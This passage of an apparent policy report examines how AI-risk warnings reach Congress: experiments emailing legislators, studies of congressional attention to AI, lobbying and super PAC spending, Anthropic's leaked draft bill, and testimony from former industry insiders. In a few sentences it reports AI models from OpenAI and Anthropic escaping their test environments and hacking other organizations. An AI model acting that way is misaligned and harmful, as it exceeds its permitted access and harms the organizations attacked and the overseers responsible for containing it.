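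This result is a poor basis for a separate strategy for each party, for two reasons. First, Purtle and colleagues assigned whole states to each version, to stop colleagues in one legislature from comparing emails. Legislators from the same state tend to behave alike, so the thousands of legislators across the 50 states were not independent observations. Once the researchers allowed for this, the overall advantage of the cost email was no longer statistically significant, and the party difference comes from an analysis without that correction. Second, the additional opens led to no clear increase in further engagement. With the cost email, 3.3% of legislators clicked through to the policy brief, compared with 2.9% with the national one, a gap that chance could easily produce. Only 16 of the 6,509 legislators asked to consult the researchers after the first mailing.

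### Whether stories help

Stories did well in the AI experiment, but they do not always help, and much seems to depend on who tells them. In *The power of lived experience in optimizing US policymakers’ engagement*, Long and colleagues (2024) ran five trials of emailed fact sheets about substance use. When senders described their own experience of addiction, or explained why they had chosen to study it, more policymakers clicked on the fact sheet. When senders told somebody else's story, fewer policymakers opened the email, replied to it or clicked. Long suggested in Brennen's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* (2025) that recipients may find secondhand stories inauthentic.

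Even this pattern has exceptions. In the fifth trial, emails with a story of addiction drew more replies than the control whether or not the sender had lived through it. Schiff and Schiff's result does not fit a simple rule against telling other people's stories either, because the Robert Williams story came from a think tank rather than from Williams. The first trial's result was also barely statistically significant.

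For *Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy* (2023), Bochon, Dean and colleagues invited 263 politicians and officials in Canada's Northwest Territories to an online briefing. Half of the invitations included stories about two women affected by government policies. Four of the 133 people sent the stories attended, compared with 10 of the 130 others. With numbers this small, the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the stories helped. Some people who had not replied later gave reasons unrelated to the invitation's wording, namely travel and hunting season.

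Stories may also divide the parties. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that stories can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. Purtle and colleagues describe a survey experiment on the same subject in which fictional stories about affected people lowered support among Republicans and raised it among Democrats. This is more worrying for an advocate than a low click rate, because a story that sounds like the other party's case may reduce a legislator's support.

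If the results of the addiction trials carry over to AI, some warnings will be easier to deliver than others. A laid-off worker can write to Congress about losing a job, and a parent can write about what a chatbot told their child, but nobody can write from experience about human extinction. The closest equivalent is probably a researcher explaining why they came to work on the problem, much like the emails about choosing to study addiction. None of the trials tested this with AI.

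### Whether Congress follows the public

Email experiments measure the response to one message. Daniel Schiff, who co-wrote the AI experiment, also studied whether members of Congress talk more about AI when the public does. For *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), he collected about 4.9 million public posts on Twitter with the hashtag "#AI", 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019.

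He sorted them with lists of keywords for three frames. The innovation frame covered economic growth and industry, the competition frame covered rivalry with other countries, above all China, and the ethics frame covered subjects such as bias, human rights, accountability and safety. A post counted toward each frame for which it contained at least one keyword. Among the posts from Congress, 417 used the innovation frame, 413 the ethics frame and 187 the competition frame. This method is consistent and can handle millions of posts, but it identifies what a post is about and not what the writer thinks, so a senator's post mocking worries about biased software would probably count toward ethics.

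Schiff then added up the posts for each week and tested whether members of Congress posted more in weeks when the public did. The table shows how many extra posts from Congress accompanied an increase of one standard deviation, a typical swing from the average, in public posts. The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if none existed. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant.

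| Subject of the posts | Average weekly posts from Congress | Extra posts | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress's attention to AI in general and to its economic side, but not to its ethical side. The table compares posts from the same week, so it cannot show who posted first. To test that, he used a second model, which predicts each group's posts from all three groups' posts in the previous two weeks. Increases in public posts tended to precede increases in Congress's posts, both for AI in general and for innovation, but not the reverse. Public posts accounted for about 9–10% of the variation in how much members posted about AI.

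To "lead" in this sense is to help predict what comes next, as a falling barometer helps predict a storm. Enthusiasts may post about a striking new product the afternoon it is released, and a congressional office may post about it a week later without anyone there having read their posts. Schiff warns that the results do not safely establish cause, but he thinks a hidden common cause is less likely because the influence seems to run mostly one way. A busy week in Congress went with only a 2.4% increase in public posts. But the public was already posting more than 31,000 times a week, so even 753 more posts were a small percentage increase. That link was also statistically significant, as one would expect if both groups were reacting to the same news.

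The finding on ethics is also less certain than it sounds. The estimated effect was smaller than for innovation and could be due to chance, but it was not necessarily zero. The p-values imply a standard error of nearly 0.2 posts for each estimate, about as large as the gap between them, so the data cannot show that Congress responded less to the public on ethics than on innovation.

Over those years, ethics went from almost none of the posts about AI by members of Congress to roughly half, while its share of the public's posts rose only from 5–6% to about 8%. Much of the members' interest must have come from somewhere other than Twitter's AI enthusiasts. Academics, campaigners and journalists are plausible sources, although Schiff's model showed no significant link between the *New York Times*' coverage of AI ethics and congressional posts about it.

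Members of Congress also have little reason to treat people who put "#AI" in their posts as typical voters, since many of these people probably work in technology or sell it. Schiff notes that a 2019 study of 100 policy topics by Barberá and colleagues found that the general public did not lead Congress, while more attentive groups had a modest influence. CSMaP's *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025) similarly reports that state legislators responded most to politically engaged members of the public. A small number of committed constituents may therefore matter more than the total volume of talk about AI.

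### From state inboxes to Congress

Schiff and Schiff chose state legislators partly because there are enough of them for a large experiment. Some state legislatures meet for only a month a year and have few staff, so an outside email may be one of the few sources of help a legislator has on a technical subject. A congressional office, by contrast, has legislative assistants, the Congressional Research Service and a steady supply of lobbyists.

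The email trials on addiction included federal as well as state policymakers, but only those who already worked on substance use or spoke about it. *Can citizen pressure influence politicians' communication about climate change?* (2020) tested whether emails from constituents changed what 335 members of Canada's federal Parliament said on Twitter. Overall, members who received the emails posted no more in favor of climate action than those who did not, though there was some evidence of an increase among members of the governing Liberal Party. After interviewing political staffers, the researchers suggested that campaign emails do little to persuade politicians. These findings are a reason not to read much into the large totals of constituent messages that groups such as ControlAI report, although strict party discipline gives Canadian backbenchers less freedom to respond than members of Congress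 have.

A click is weak evidence of a legislator's position. An assistant can open a fact sheet out of curiosity or to prepare arguments against it, and researchers usually cannot tell whether the legislator or an employee clicked. Engagement also falls off quickly, even within a single email. In Purtle and colleagues' study, nearly 19% of legislators opened the first email, about 3% clicked and 0.3% asked for help. A vote or a cosponsorship would come much later, if at all.

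Adam Zelizer, who studies how legislators make decisions, has tested something closer to an advocate's meeting. In *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, published by the Niskanen Center, he describes briefing about 75 members of a Southern state legislature on bills they were considering. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and randomly chose four for each legislator, so he could compare the positions of members who had been briefed on a bill with those of members who had not. He is optimistic about how legislators use information, but he was working for a caucus of the legislators' own colleagues, and an outside campaigner who asks for a half-hour meeting does not start with the same trust.

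The AI studies are also limited by their age. The email experiment predates ChatGPT, and the Twitter data end three years before it. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in the spring of 2022 and about 500 a year later, after ChatGPT's release. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out other influences during that year, but such a large change is a reason not to assume that legislators would respond in 2026 as they did in 2021.

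Party differences may also have changed since 2021, when AI was a new subject and few legislators had a party line to follow. An ethics email that appealed equally to both parties then might not do so now. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) uses a survey and a case study to examine how AI policy becomes partisan.

### The missing test of extinction warnings

No known published experiment has tested AI messages on federal staff, or warnings of extinction on legislators at any level. Advocates who want to speak bluntly about extinction and those who prefer a softer approach therefore both rely on their own impressions and on studies of other people.

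*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched 89 attendees' answers from before and after a March 2026 talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on extinction risk from AI. After the talk, their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development was 70%. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while among self-described experts, 20% lowered theirs and none raised it. This might encourage advocates, since most congressional staffers are closer to the newcomers. But the audience chose to come, there was no control group, and Soares co-wrote the book. Attendees may also have given answers just after the talk that they would not stand by a month later.

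The polling firm Engagious looked for an approach that would work across party lines. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women registered their reactions to messages about AI risk. The case for safety rules that appealed to all of them began with present problems, such as jobs, data centers and harm to children. It then moved to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and finally to future catastrophes. The focus groups give some support to a more gradual approach than ControlAI's direct one, but the participants were members of the public, who do not have to draft bills or defend votes.

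An experiment could compare the two openings by assigning them at random to congressional offices. The main difficulty is that Congress has only 535 offices. If they were split into two groups, and 10% of those sent the usual email agreed to a meeting, a better email would have to raise that rate to about 18% for the experiment to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A 34% relative increase, like the one from stories in the state experiment, would raise the rate only to 13.4%, and the experiment would usually miss it. Researchers could enlarge the sample by writing to several staffers in each office, but staffers in the same office share emails with each other, so their responses would not be independent.

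## What lobbying and election spending records show

Nobody has run an experiment to show which warnings work on Congress, but federal law requires records of much of the money people spend to influence it. Paid lobbyists and their clients file reports with Congress every quarter. Super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). AI companies and the groups that want stricter rules for them appear in both sets of records. Their spending is fairly easy to find, though it is much harder to determine what it achieved.

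### What a lobbying report contains

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a lobbying firm files a quarterly report for each client, and a company or nonprofit with its own lobbyists files for itself. The report names the client and the lobbyists, gives the amount spent on lobbying, rounded to the nearest $10,000, and lists the subjects the lobbyists worked on, often with bill numbers. It also states whether they contacted the House, the Senate or a federal agency.

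Anthropic, for example, reported spending nearly $2 million on lobbying from April to June 2026, on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its lobbyists met lawmakers in both chambers and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. The law does not require Anthropic to name those lawmakers or to say whether it supported or opposed any of the bills it discussed with them.

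These reports omit much other persuasion. Someone who spends less than a fifth of their working time for a client on lobbying does not count as a lobbyist, so a chief executive can call a senator without registering. PauseAI's volunteers do not appear because they are unpaid. Groups can also leave out most of what they spend on getting the public to write to Congress, as ControlAI does with its messaging tool.

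### What the companies spend

Anthropic and OpenAI have only recently begun spending heavily on lobbying. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that they spent a combined $3.17 million in the second quarter of 2026, of which Anthropic spent $1.97 million. The older technology companies spend more. Quartz (2026) gives Meta's total for the same quarter, and Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* article, gives half-year totals for Google and Microsoft.

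| Company | Lobbying per quarter | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | April–June 2026 |
| Google | about $3.3 million | average, January–June 2026 |
| Microsoft | about $2.5 million | average, January–June 2026 |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | April–June 2026 |
| OpenAI | $1.20 million | April–June 2026 |
| Nvidia | less than $1.97 million | April–June 2026 |

Together, the six companies spent roughly $15–17 million a quarter. Meta's spending barely changed in the third quarter, at $5.9 million, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). The AI specialists' spending kept rising. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of the government watchdog POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million combined, 22% more than in the second quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier.

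These totals are inexact. POGO's percentages imply that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but by the figures in the table they spent at most $5.1 million. Quartz reported that five companies spent $21.25 million that quarter, nearly the same as in the quarter before, but Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted only $20 million in that earlier quarter for 11 companies and their trade associations. Double counting may explain some of these differences. A company with its own lobbyists includes its payments to outside firms in its total, and the outside firms report the same payments as income, so adding up all the reports counts that money twice.

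The groups that press for safety rules, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, the AI Policy Network, Encode and the Center for AI Safety's action fund, work on a much smaller scale. The same six companies employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune (2026), which is more than one for every two members of Congress. The Center for AI Policy never had more than about ten employees, so the companies had about 30 lobbyists for each person on its staff. This comparison is rough, because it doesn't measure spending and many of the 307 probably work for outside firms that have other clients too.

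Most of the companies also lobby on many subjects besides AI. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) lists content moderation, digital taxes, trade, privacy, online safety and copyright among the subjects the five largest lobby on. Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025 and almost the same amount a year later, although Congress gave AI far more attention in 2026. This suggests that AI does not account for most of Meta's lobbying.

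Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. But each lobbying report gives a single sum for all of its subjects, so any figure for AI alone depends on how the analyst treats a client who lobbied on AI, taxes and copyright in the same quarter.

The companies differ on regulation, and POGO notes that some favor more oversight. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". He is right that industry outspends advocacy groups, but election records show that not all of the industry's money is on that side.

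### Two networks of super PACs

In the 2026 midterms, AI companies and their investors funded two rival political networks. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and uniform national rules that would override state laws (preemption). Public First launched a few months later to oppose it and supports stronger safeguards. Two former members of Congress founded Public First. They are Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, and Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat who has also led Americans for Responsible Innovation.

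| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Large donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million); Anthropic (at least $20 million, to a related nonprofit) |
| Parties | One arm for each | One arm for each |
| New York's 12th district | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

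*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's gift went to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the group not use it on elections. The gift therefore does not count as campaign spending. It may still have helped the network's campaigns indirectly, by freeing unrestricted money that the nonprofit would otherwise have spent on its other work.

Published totals for the AI industry's election spending measure different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors had given to super PACs and nonprofits by late September. Quartz reports that the industry had committed at least $265 million. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to figures cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South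 Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Of these totals, the $79 million is the best guide to what voters saw.

The FEC publishes who gave to a super PAC and which candidates it supported or opposed, but a donor can be hard to identify if the money comes through a company. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing Sledge's investigation, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

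The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and $21.3 million of that (42%) was spent for or against Bores in a single contest between Democrats. A breakdown of the networks' spending by party would therefore show a large Democratic share, but much of it would be two sets of AI investors opposing each other over one candidate.

Spending fell sharply after the primaries. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had realized how unpopular AI had become. That is plausible, but the networks may also have backed candidates in safe seats because they would almost certainly be in Congress the following January and might remember who had helped them.

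Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. This was the most that either network spent on a competitive race, but she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost, according to a tally that Stan cites. But 2026 was a bad year for Republicans almost everywhere, so these losses do not show that AI money hurt them.

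### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

Bores, a former computer engineer, was a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly. He co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. When he ran for an open House seat in Manhattan, Leading the Future set out to defeat him. It followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections, some of it to punish candidates who wanted to regulate the industry.

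*A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future describes its motives differently, saying it supports AI regulation but thinks Congress should take the lead. Bores warned that attacks like these would deter other legislators from regulating AI. Public First's supporters then came to his aid, and Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million. By the end, the AI networks had put nearly twice as much money into supporting Bores as into opposing him.

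He lost the June 23 primary to Micah Lasher, another Assembly member, as CBS News projected that night in *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026). Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so although Leading the Future spent more than $8 million and its target lost, the district still chose a Democrat who wanted AI rules.

It is hard to tell how much the money affected even the choice between Lasher and Bores. Lasher had once worked for Jerry Nadler, the retiring representative, and there were several other candidates. Bores should have won if money alone decided the result. The attack ads may have cost him votes, voters may have disliked seeing AI investors support him, or Lasher might have won anyway.

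Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny. He had warned earlier of deterrence, which would be much harder to trace because a state legislator who watched the race and decided not to write an AI bill would not appear in any FEC filing.

### Anthropic's draft bill

AI companies also warn Congress themselves. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that the industry's increasingly urgent warnings in September were meeting political resistance in Washington. Two weeks later, Speaker Mike Johnson joined AI executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

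Anthropic has gone further than most of the industry in warning of catastrophe, so its critics were surprised by what it asked for in private. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating on Capitol Hill. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if:

- the risk was foreseeable and imminent;
- it involved more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people;
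- it came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Under the bill described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court of all this. Independent evaluators would check companies' models and report any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as payment did not depend on the result. The bill would also override some state laws on frontier AI, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws.

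Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced in July. The main objections in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) concern the evaluators and the court. Evaluators could certify themselves, without standards or a license. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft would require the court to weigh the harm of blocking a model to the developer, its users and the public, but would not require it to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the bill had made him "viscerally angry", thought it would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than under existing law.

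Hashim also objected that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress. But he praised the draft's provisions on company security, and thought it handled containment failures and AI that automates AI research better than the FRONTIER Act did.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied publicly, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his answer at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that policymakers had asked what Anthropic's published proposals would look like as a bill, and that the company had shared the draft with a few offices. He promised to rewrite the preemption language, which he called "not precise enough", and to make clear that states could still regulate evaluators and a company's ability to shut down a model. He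 defended the use of a court on the grounds that the power to halt a model is open to abuse, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses that power.

Cimino also pointed out that the thresholds came from California law. This defense is weaker than it seems, because California uses them to decide which dangers a company must plan for and report, a fairly small burden. For emergency action, a government might reasonably want to act before it can show that 50 people are likely to die.

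The critics and the company disagree about how the draft would affect federal power. Stanciuc reports that it barred any agency or official other than Commerce from suspending a model. Cimino maintained that it left the government's national security powers and export controls intact. If he is right, the federal government would keep other ways to stop a dangerous model, and Calvin's objection would apply mainly to state authorities. Mowshowitz still objected, arguing that the government must be able to remove a dangerous model before arguing about it in court, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone.

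The leak also shows how little a lobbying report contains. Anthropic's spring report listed "AI safety standards", and a reader who knew of the company's warnings might have assumed it was asking for the toughest standards available. The draft shows that a well-funded company can offer a congressional office a whole bill, which Akash did not have when staffers asked him for one.

Warnings from a company also invite suspicion. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that lawmakers and the White House were losing patience with the industry's leaders. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei in October to object to alarmist statements. He saw a contradiction between warning of extinction and preparing to sell shares to the public.

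### The Warren–Blumenthal inquiry

That same week, on October 6, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and Richard Blumenthal released a letter asking Trump administration officials whether the companies had weakened the federal government's safety testing. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) first reported the letter, which was about industry influence on a framework for reviewing frontier models. The White House had not published the framework, though a coalition had asked for its release in a September 9 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

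The Chinese-language article *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策，要求披露监管框架修改过程*, by 李, recounts the senators' version of events. In May 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director drafted a plan for a mandatory 60-day government evaluation of frontier models, followed by 75 days of testing with a limited group of users. The plan would have let the government block any model that posed an unacceptable risk. After executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected, the administration narrowed the plan and made it voluntary. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI then reportedly raised concerns with President Trump, and the testing period fell from 90 days to 30. Trump signed the resulting executive order in June.

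This comes closer to showing an effect than anything in the lobbying reports, because the text of a policy changed after particular people objected to it. But Warren and Blumenthal were relying on press reports, and the administration, which generally favored light regulation, might have softened the draft without any calls from executives. According to the account, Anthropic was among the companies that opposed mandatory evaluation while its leaders were warning of catastrophe. That is awkward for Anthropic, though a company can support testing in general and oppose a particular scheme.

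The senators asked for successive drafts, records of meetings and messages with companies, and the companies' answers to a 31-item questionnaire by October 19. They also asked whether officials had consulted independent evaluators, consumer groups or academics. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service, Warren accused the administration of "accommodating the interests of Big Tech CEOs". The two senators cannot compel an answer until their party takes over the committees in January 2027.

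### Whether money decides positions

Campaign Legal Center opposes this spending, arguing that a super PAC can decide both who wins a close race and whether the winner later supports bills that the donors oppose. The first claim is easier to check than the second.

PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) uses FEC filings to compare outside spending by all interest groups with the 2026 results. The side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, or 69%. Yet only 44% of the money in general elections backed a winner, because so much of it went to expensive races that the better-funded side lost. The main Republican Senate super PAC spent only 3% of its money on the winning side, compared with 100% for its Democratic counterpart, WinSenate. This gap mostly reflects a Democratic landslide and is far too large to reflect how skillfully each group spent its money. The 69% figure does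 not prove that money wins elections, since donors like to support candidates who already look likely to win.

The second claim has a similar problem, because the groups look for candidates who already share their views. Leading the Future backs those who favor light regulation, and Public First backs those who favor stronger rules. When the winners vote as their supporters hoped, some may be returning a favor, but others would have voted that way without the money. Bores, for example, had written his AI law before anyone in the industry spent millions on him.

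Lobbying totals can also make lobbying look less effective than it was. Companies lobby more when Congress threatens to regulate them. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms. If some of those bills pass, the record will show heavy lobbying followed by regulation, and a reader could conclude that the lobbying had failed, even though the bills might have been much tougher without it.

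The evidence that money buys access is better. In a 2016 experiment, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet with its members, all of them campaign donors. The group told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that the visitors were donors. In those offices, senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often. The experiment did not test whether donors changed anyone's mind, but the difference in access matters to advocates who rarely get past a legislative assistant.

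The new Congress will allow a more direct test of the super PACs' influence. Researchers could compare members who held the same views on AI before the election but differed in whether they received support from one of the networks. If the two groups then voted differently, money would be a more likely explanation than it is now. The networks' preference for safe seats may help, because many safe-seat members with similar views will have received nothing.

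## Warnings from inside the industry: hearings, letters and September 2026

Some of the warnings that reach Congress come from people who build AI or used to. They know things that a company's lobbyist has no reason to volunteer, such as which safety checks the company rushed, and a few have given up a lot of money to speak. Insiders can post warnings online, but they need an invitation to testify at a hearing.

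### Who gets to testify

The committee chair decides which hearings to hold and invites most of the witnesses. Staff suggest them, often people whose work they know or who have briefed them before. The minority usually picks a smaller number. House rules also entitle the minority to at least one day of its own witnesses on the subject of a hearing, but only if the chair schedules one. Committees can subpoena people who refuse to come, which matters more with chief executives than with a former employee who is eager to talk.

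House Democrats ran into this limit in August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had left test environments and hacked other organizations. Rep. Greg Casar's office announced that he had led 18 members in asking Speaker Mike Johnson for open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (*Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs*, 2026). The Next Web counted five letters from House and Senate members by then, but no hearings or subpoenas.

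### The 2024 hearing with former insiders

On September 17, 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate and could choose the witnesses, a Judiciary subcommittee heard four people who had worked at leading AI companies or helped to oversee one. Richard Blumenthal chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) records the hearing.

Hawley said he valued these witnesses because people who had left the companies had less reason to sound optimistic. The subcommittee had already heard from many executives, who in his view "always seem to have a very significant financial interest" in their own predictions.

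Helen Toner, who served on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 to 2023, said the biggest gap she saw between insiders and the public concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she described as AI roughly as capable as a human. Outsiders tended to treat AGI as science fiction or marketing, she said, while the companies treated it as a serious goal. Many employees thought they might reach it in 10 or 20 years, and some thought it might take one to three. Many of the same people believed that success could lead to human extinction. Toner gave no forecast of her own and said she did not know how much time was left or how hard such systems would be to control.

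William Saunders had resigned from OpenAI that February after three years on a team that looked for ways to control future AI systems. That team no longer existed. He thought someone could plausibly build AGI within three years. He also said that, for long periods, he and hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4.

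The other two witnesses raised different concerns. David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, talked mostly about election deepfakes and the collapse of voluntary commitments. He told the senators that some companies compare regulators to a bear chasing a group of runners, where a company is safe as long as a competitor is slower. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, said companies gather data without consent and release systems without studying who might be harmed. Her opening statement did not mention extinction. The witnesses described at least three different sets of concerns that day, although Toner, Saunders and Mitchell all supported protection for whistleblowers.

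Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the same subcommittee in 2023 that OpenAI tested its systems extensively and brought in outside experts before releasing them. Hawley read this out and asked Toner whether it was accurate. She replied that one could describe the company's activities that way, but that the real issues were how much testing was enough and who decided. She had already given the example of GPT-4, which Microsoft launched to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the joint board it had set up with OpenAI to approve releases.

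Toner took that example from press reports because she still had confidentiality obligations to OpenAI. Insiders are most valuable when they share what nobody else knows, but they have often promised to keep that information confidential. Saunders therefore asked Congress for legal protection and a clear point of contact in government.

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who led the hearing, had already drafted a framework for licensing and independent oversight. The hearing gave them witnesses who supported the framework. Two years later Hawley was still promoting a bill with Blumenthal to test advanced AI, and Congress had not passed it.

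### The April 2026 roundtable

On April 16, 2026, with Republicans in control, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". A roundtable is less formal than a hearing. The guests were AI executives, academics and people who were introducing AI at large companies. The members' concerns, as listed in Rep. Dave Min's office's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), had little in common:

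| Member | What they raised |
|---|---|
| James Walkinshaw (D-Virginia) | Federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots |
| William Timmons (R-South Carolina) | AI-made pornographic images of real people |
| John McGuire (R-Virginia) | AI blocking lethal military action on moral grounds |
| Yassamin Ansari (D-Arizona) | The use of AI in the war with Iran; energy use and climate |
| Dave Min (D-California) | "A revolution" if Congress does not prepare for AI's effects |
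| Maxwell Frost (D-Florida) | Congress failing to set rules until it is too late |
| Eric Burlison (R-Missouri) | What districts can do to attract AI companies |
| Eli Crane (R-Arizona) | Whether people are "engineering our own destruction" |

Crane, a Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the question that came closest to raising extinction. McGuire also worried about control, but he feared that a model's scruples would stop it from following orders, whereas most people who warn about loss of control fear a model with too few scruples. Eight members are too few to compare the parties, but the list is a reason to doubt that only Democrats feared AI that spring.

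Crane asked whether anyone on the panel thought destruction was possible. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us", though he wanted the government to fund AI safety research seriously. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress ignored national security. A chair who picks the witnesses has a large influence on the answers. If Toner or Saunders had been on the panel, Crane would probably have heard that many people in the industry thought destruction was possible.

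### The May letter about Mythos

Many members at the roundtable were uneasy about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had announced on April 7. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and that more than 99% of them were still unpatched. The company limited access to selected customers. In May it gave members of the House Committee on Homeland Security a live demonstration, which the committee described as one of the first for Congress.

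Thirty-five House members wrote on May 13 to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates federal cybersecurity policy from the White House. Nineteen Republicans and 16 Democrats signed the letter (Rep. Latta's office, 2026). Robert Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, signed first.

The members wanted a plan for handling a flood of newly discovered software flaws, including who would check and fix them and how to keep the details from attackers. They asked for a voluntary scheme to give trusted defenders early access to powerful models. They also wanted the government to watch for sudden jumps in models' capabilities for cyberattacks, for helping with biological or chemical weapons, and for AI research. They gave Cairncross 30 days to arrange a staff briefing and 45 days to reply in writing.

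Almost all of this is about misuse, and the words "extinction" and "loss of control" do not appear. But the 19 Republicans also asked the government to monitor AI that speeds up AI research, which is central to the argument that people could lose control of AI. Framing the issue as cybersecurity may have helped win their support, and so may the modesty of the request, which proposed no new limits on developers.

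In the letter's footnotes, the signers cite Anthropic's announcement and technical report, several OpenAI publications, news stories, and two papers from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote one of the papers. Such citations are one way for an insider's proposal to reach Congress without a hearing.

That same month, Cairncross's office drafted a plan for mandatory testing of frontier models, and the administration later softened it. The letter probably did not prompt the draft, since the members had asked for a voluntary access scheme and for better monitoring, and had not asked the government to block any release.

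### Coxon's resignation

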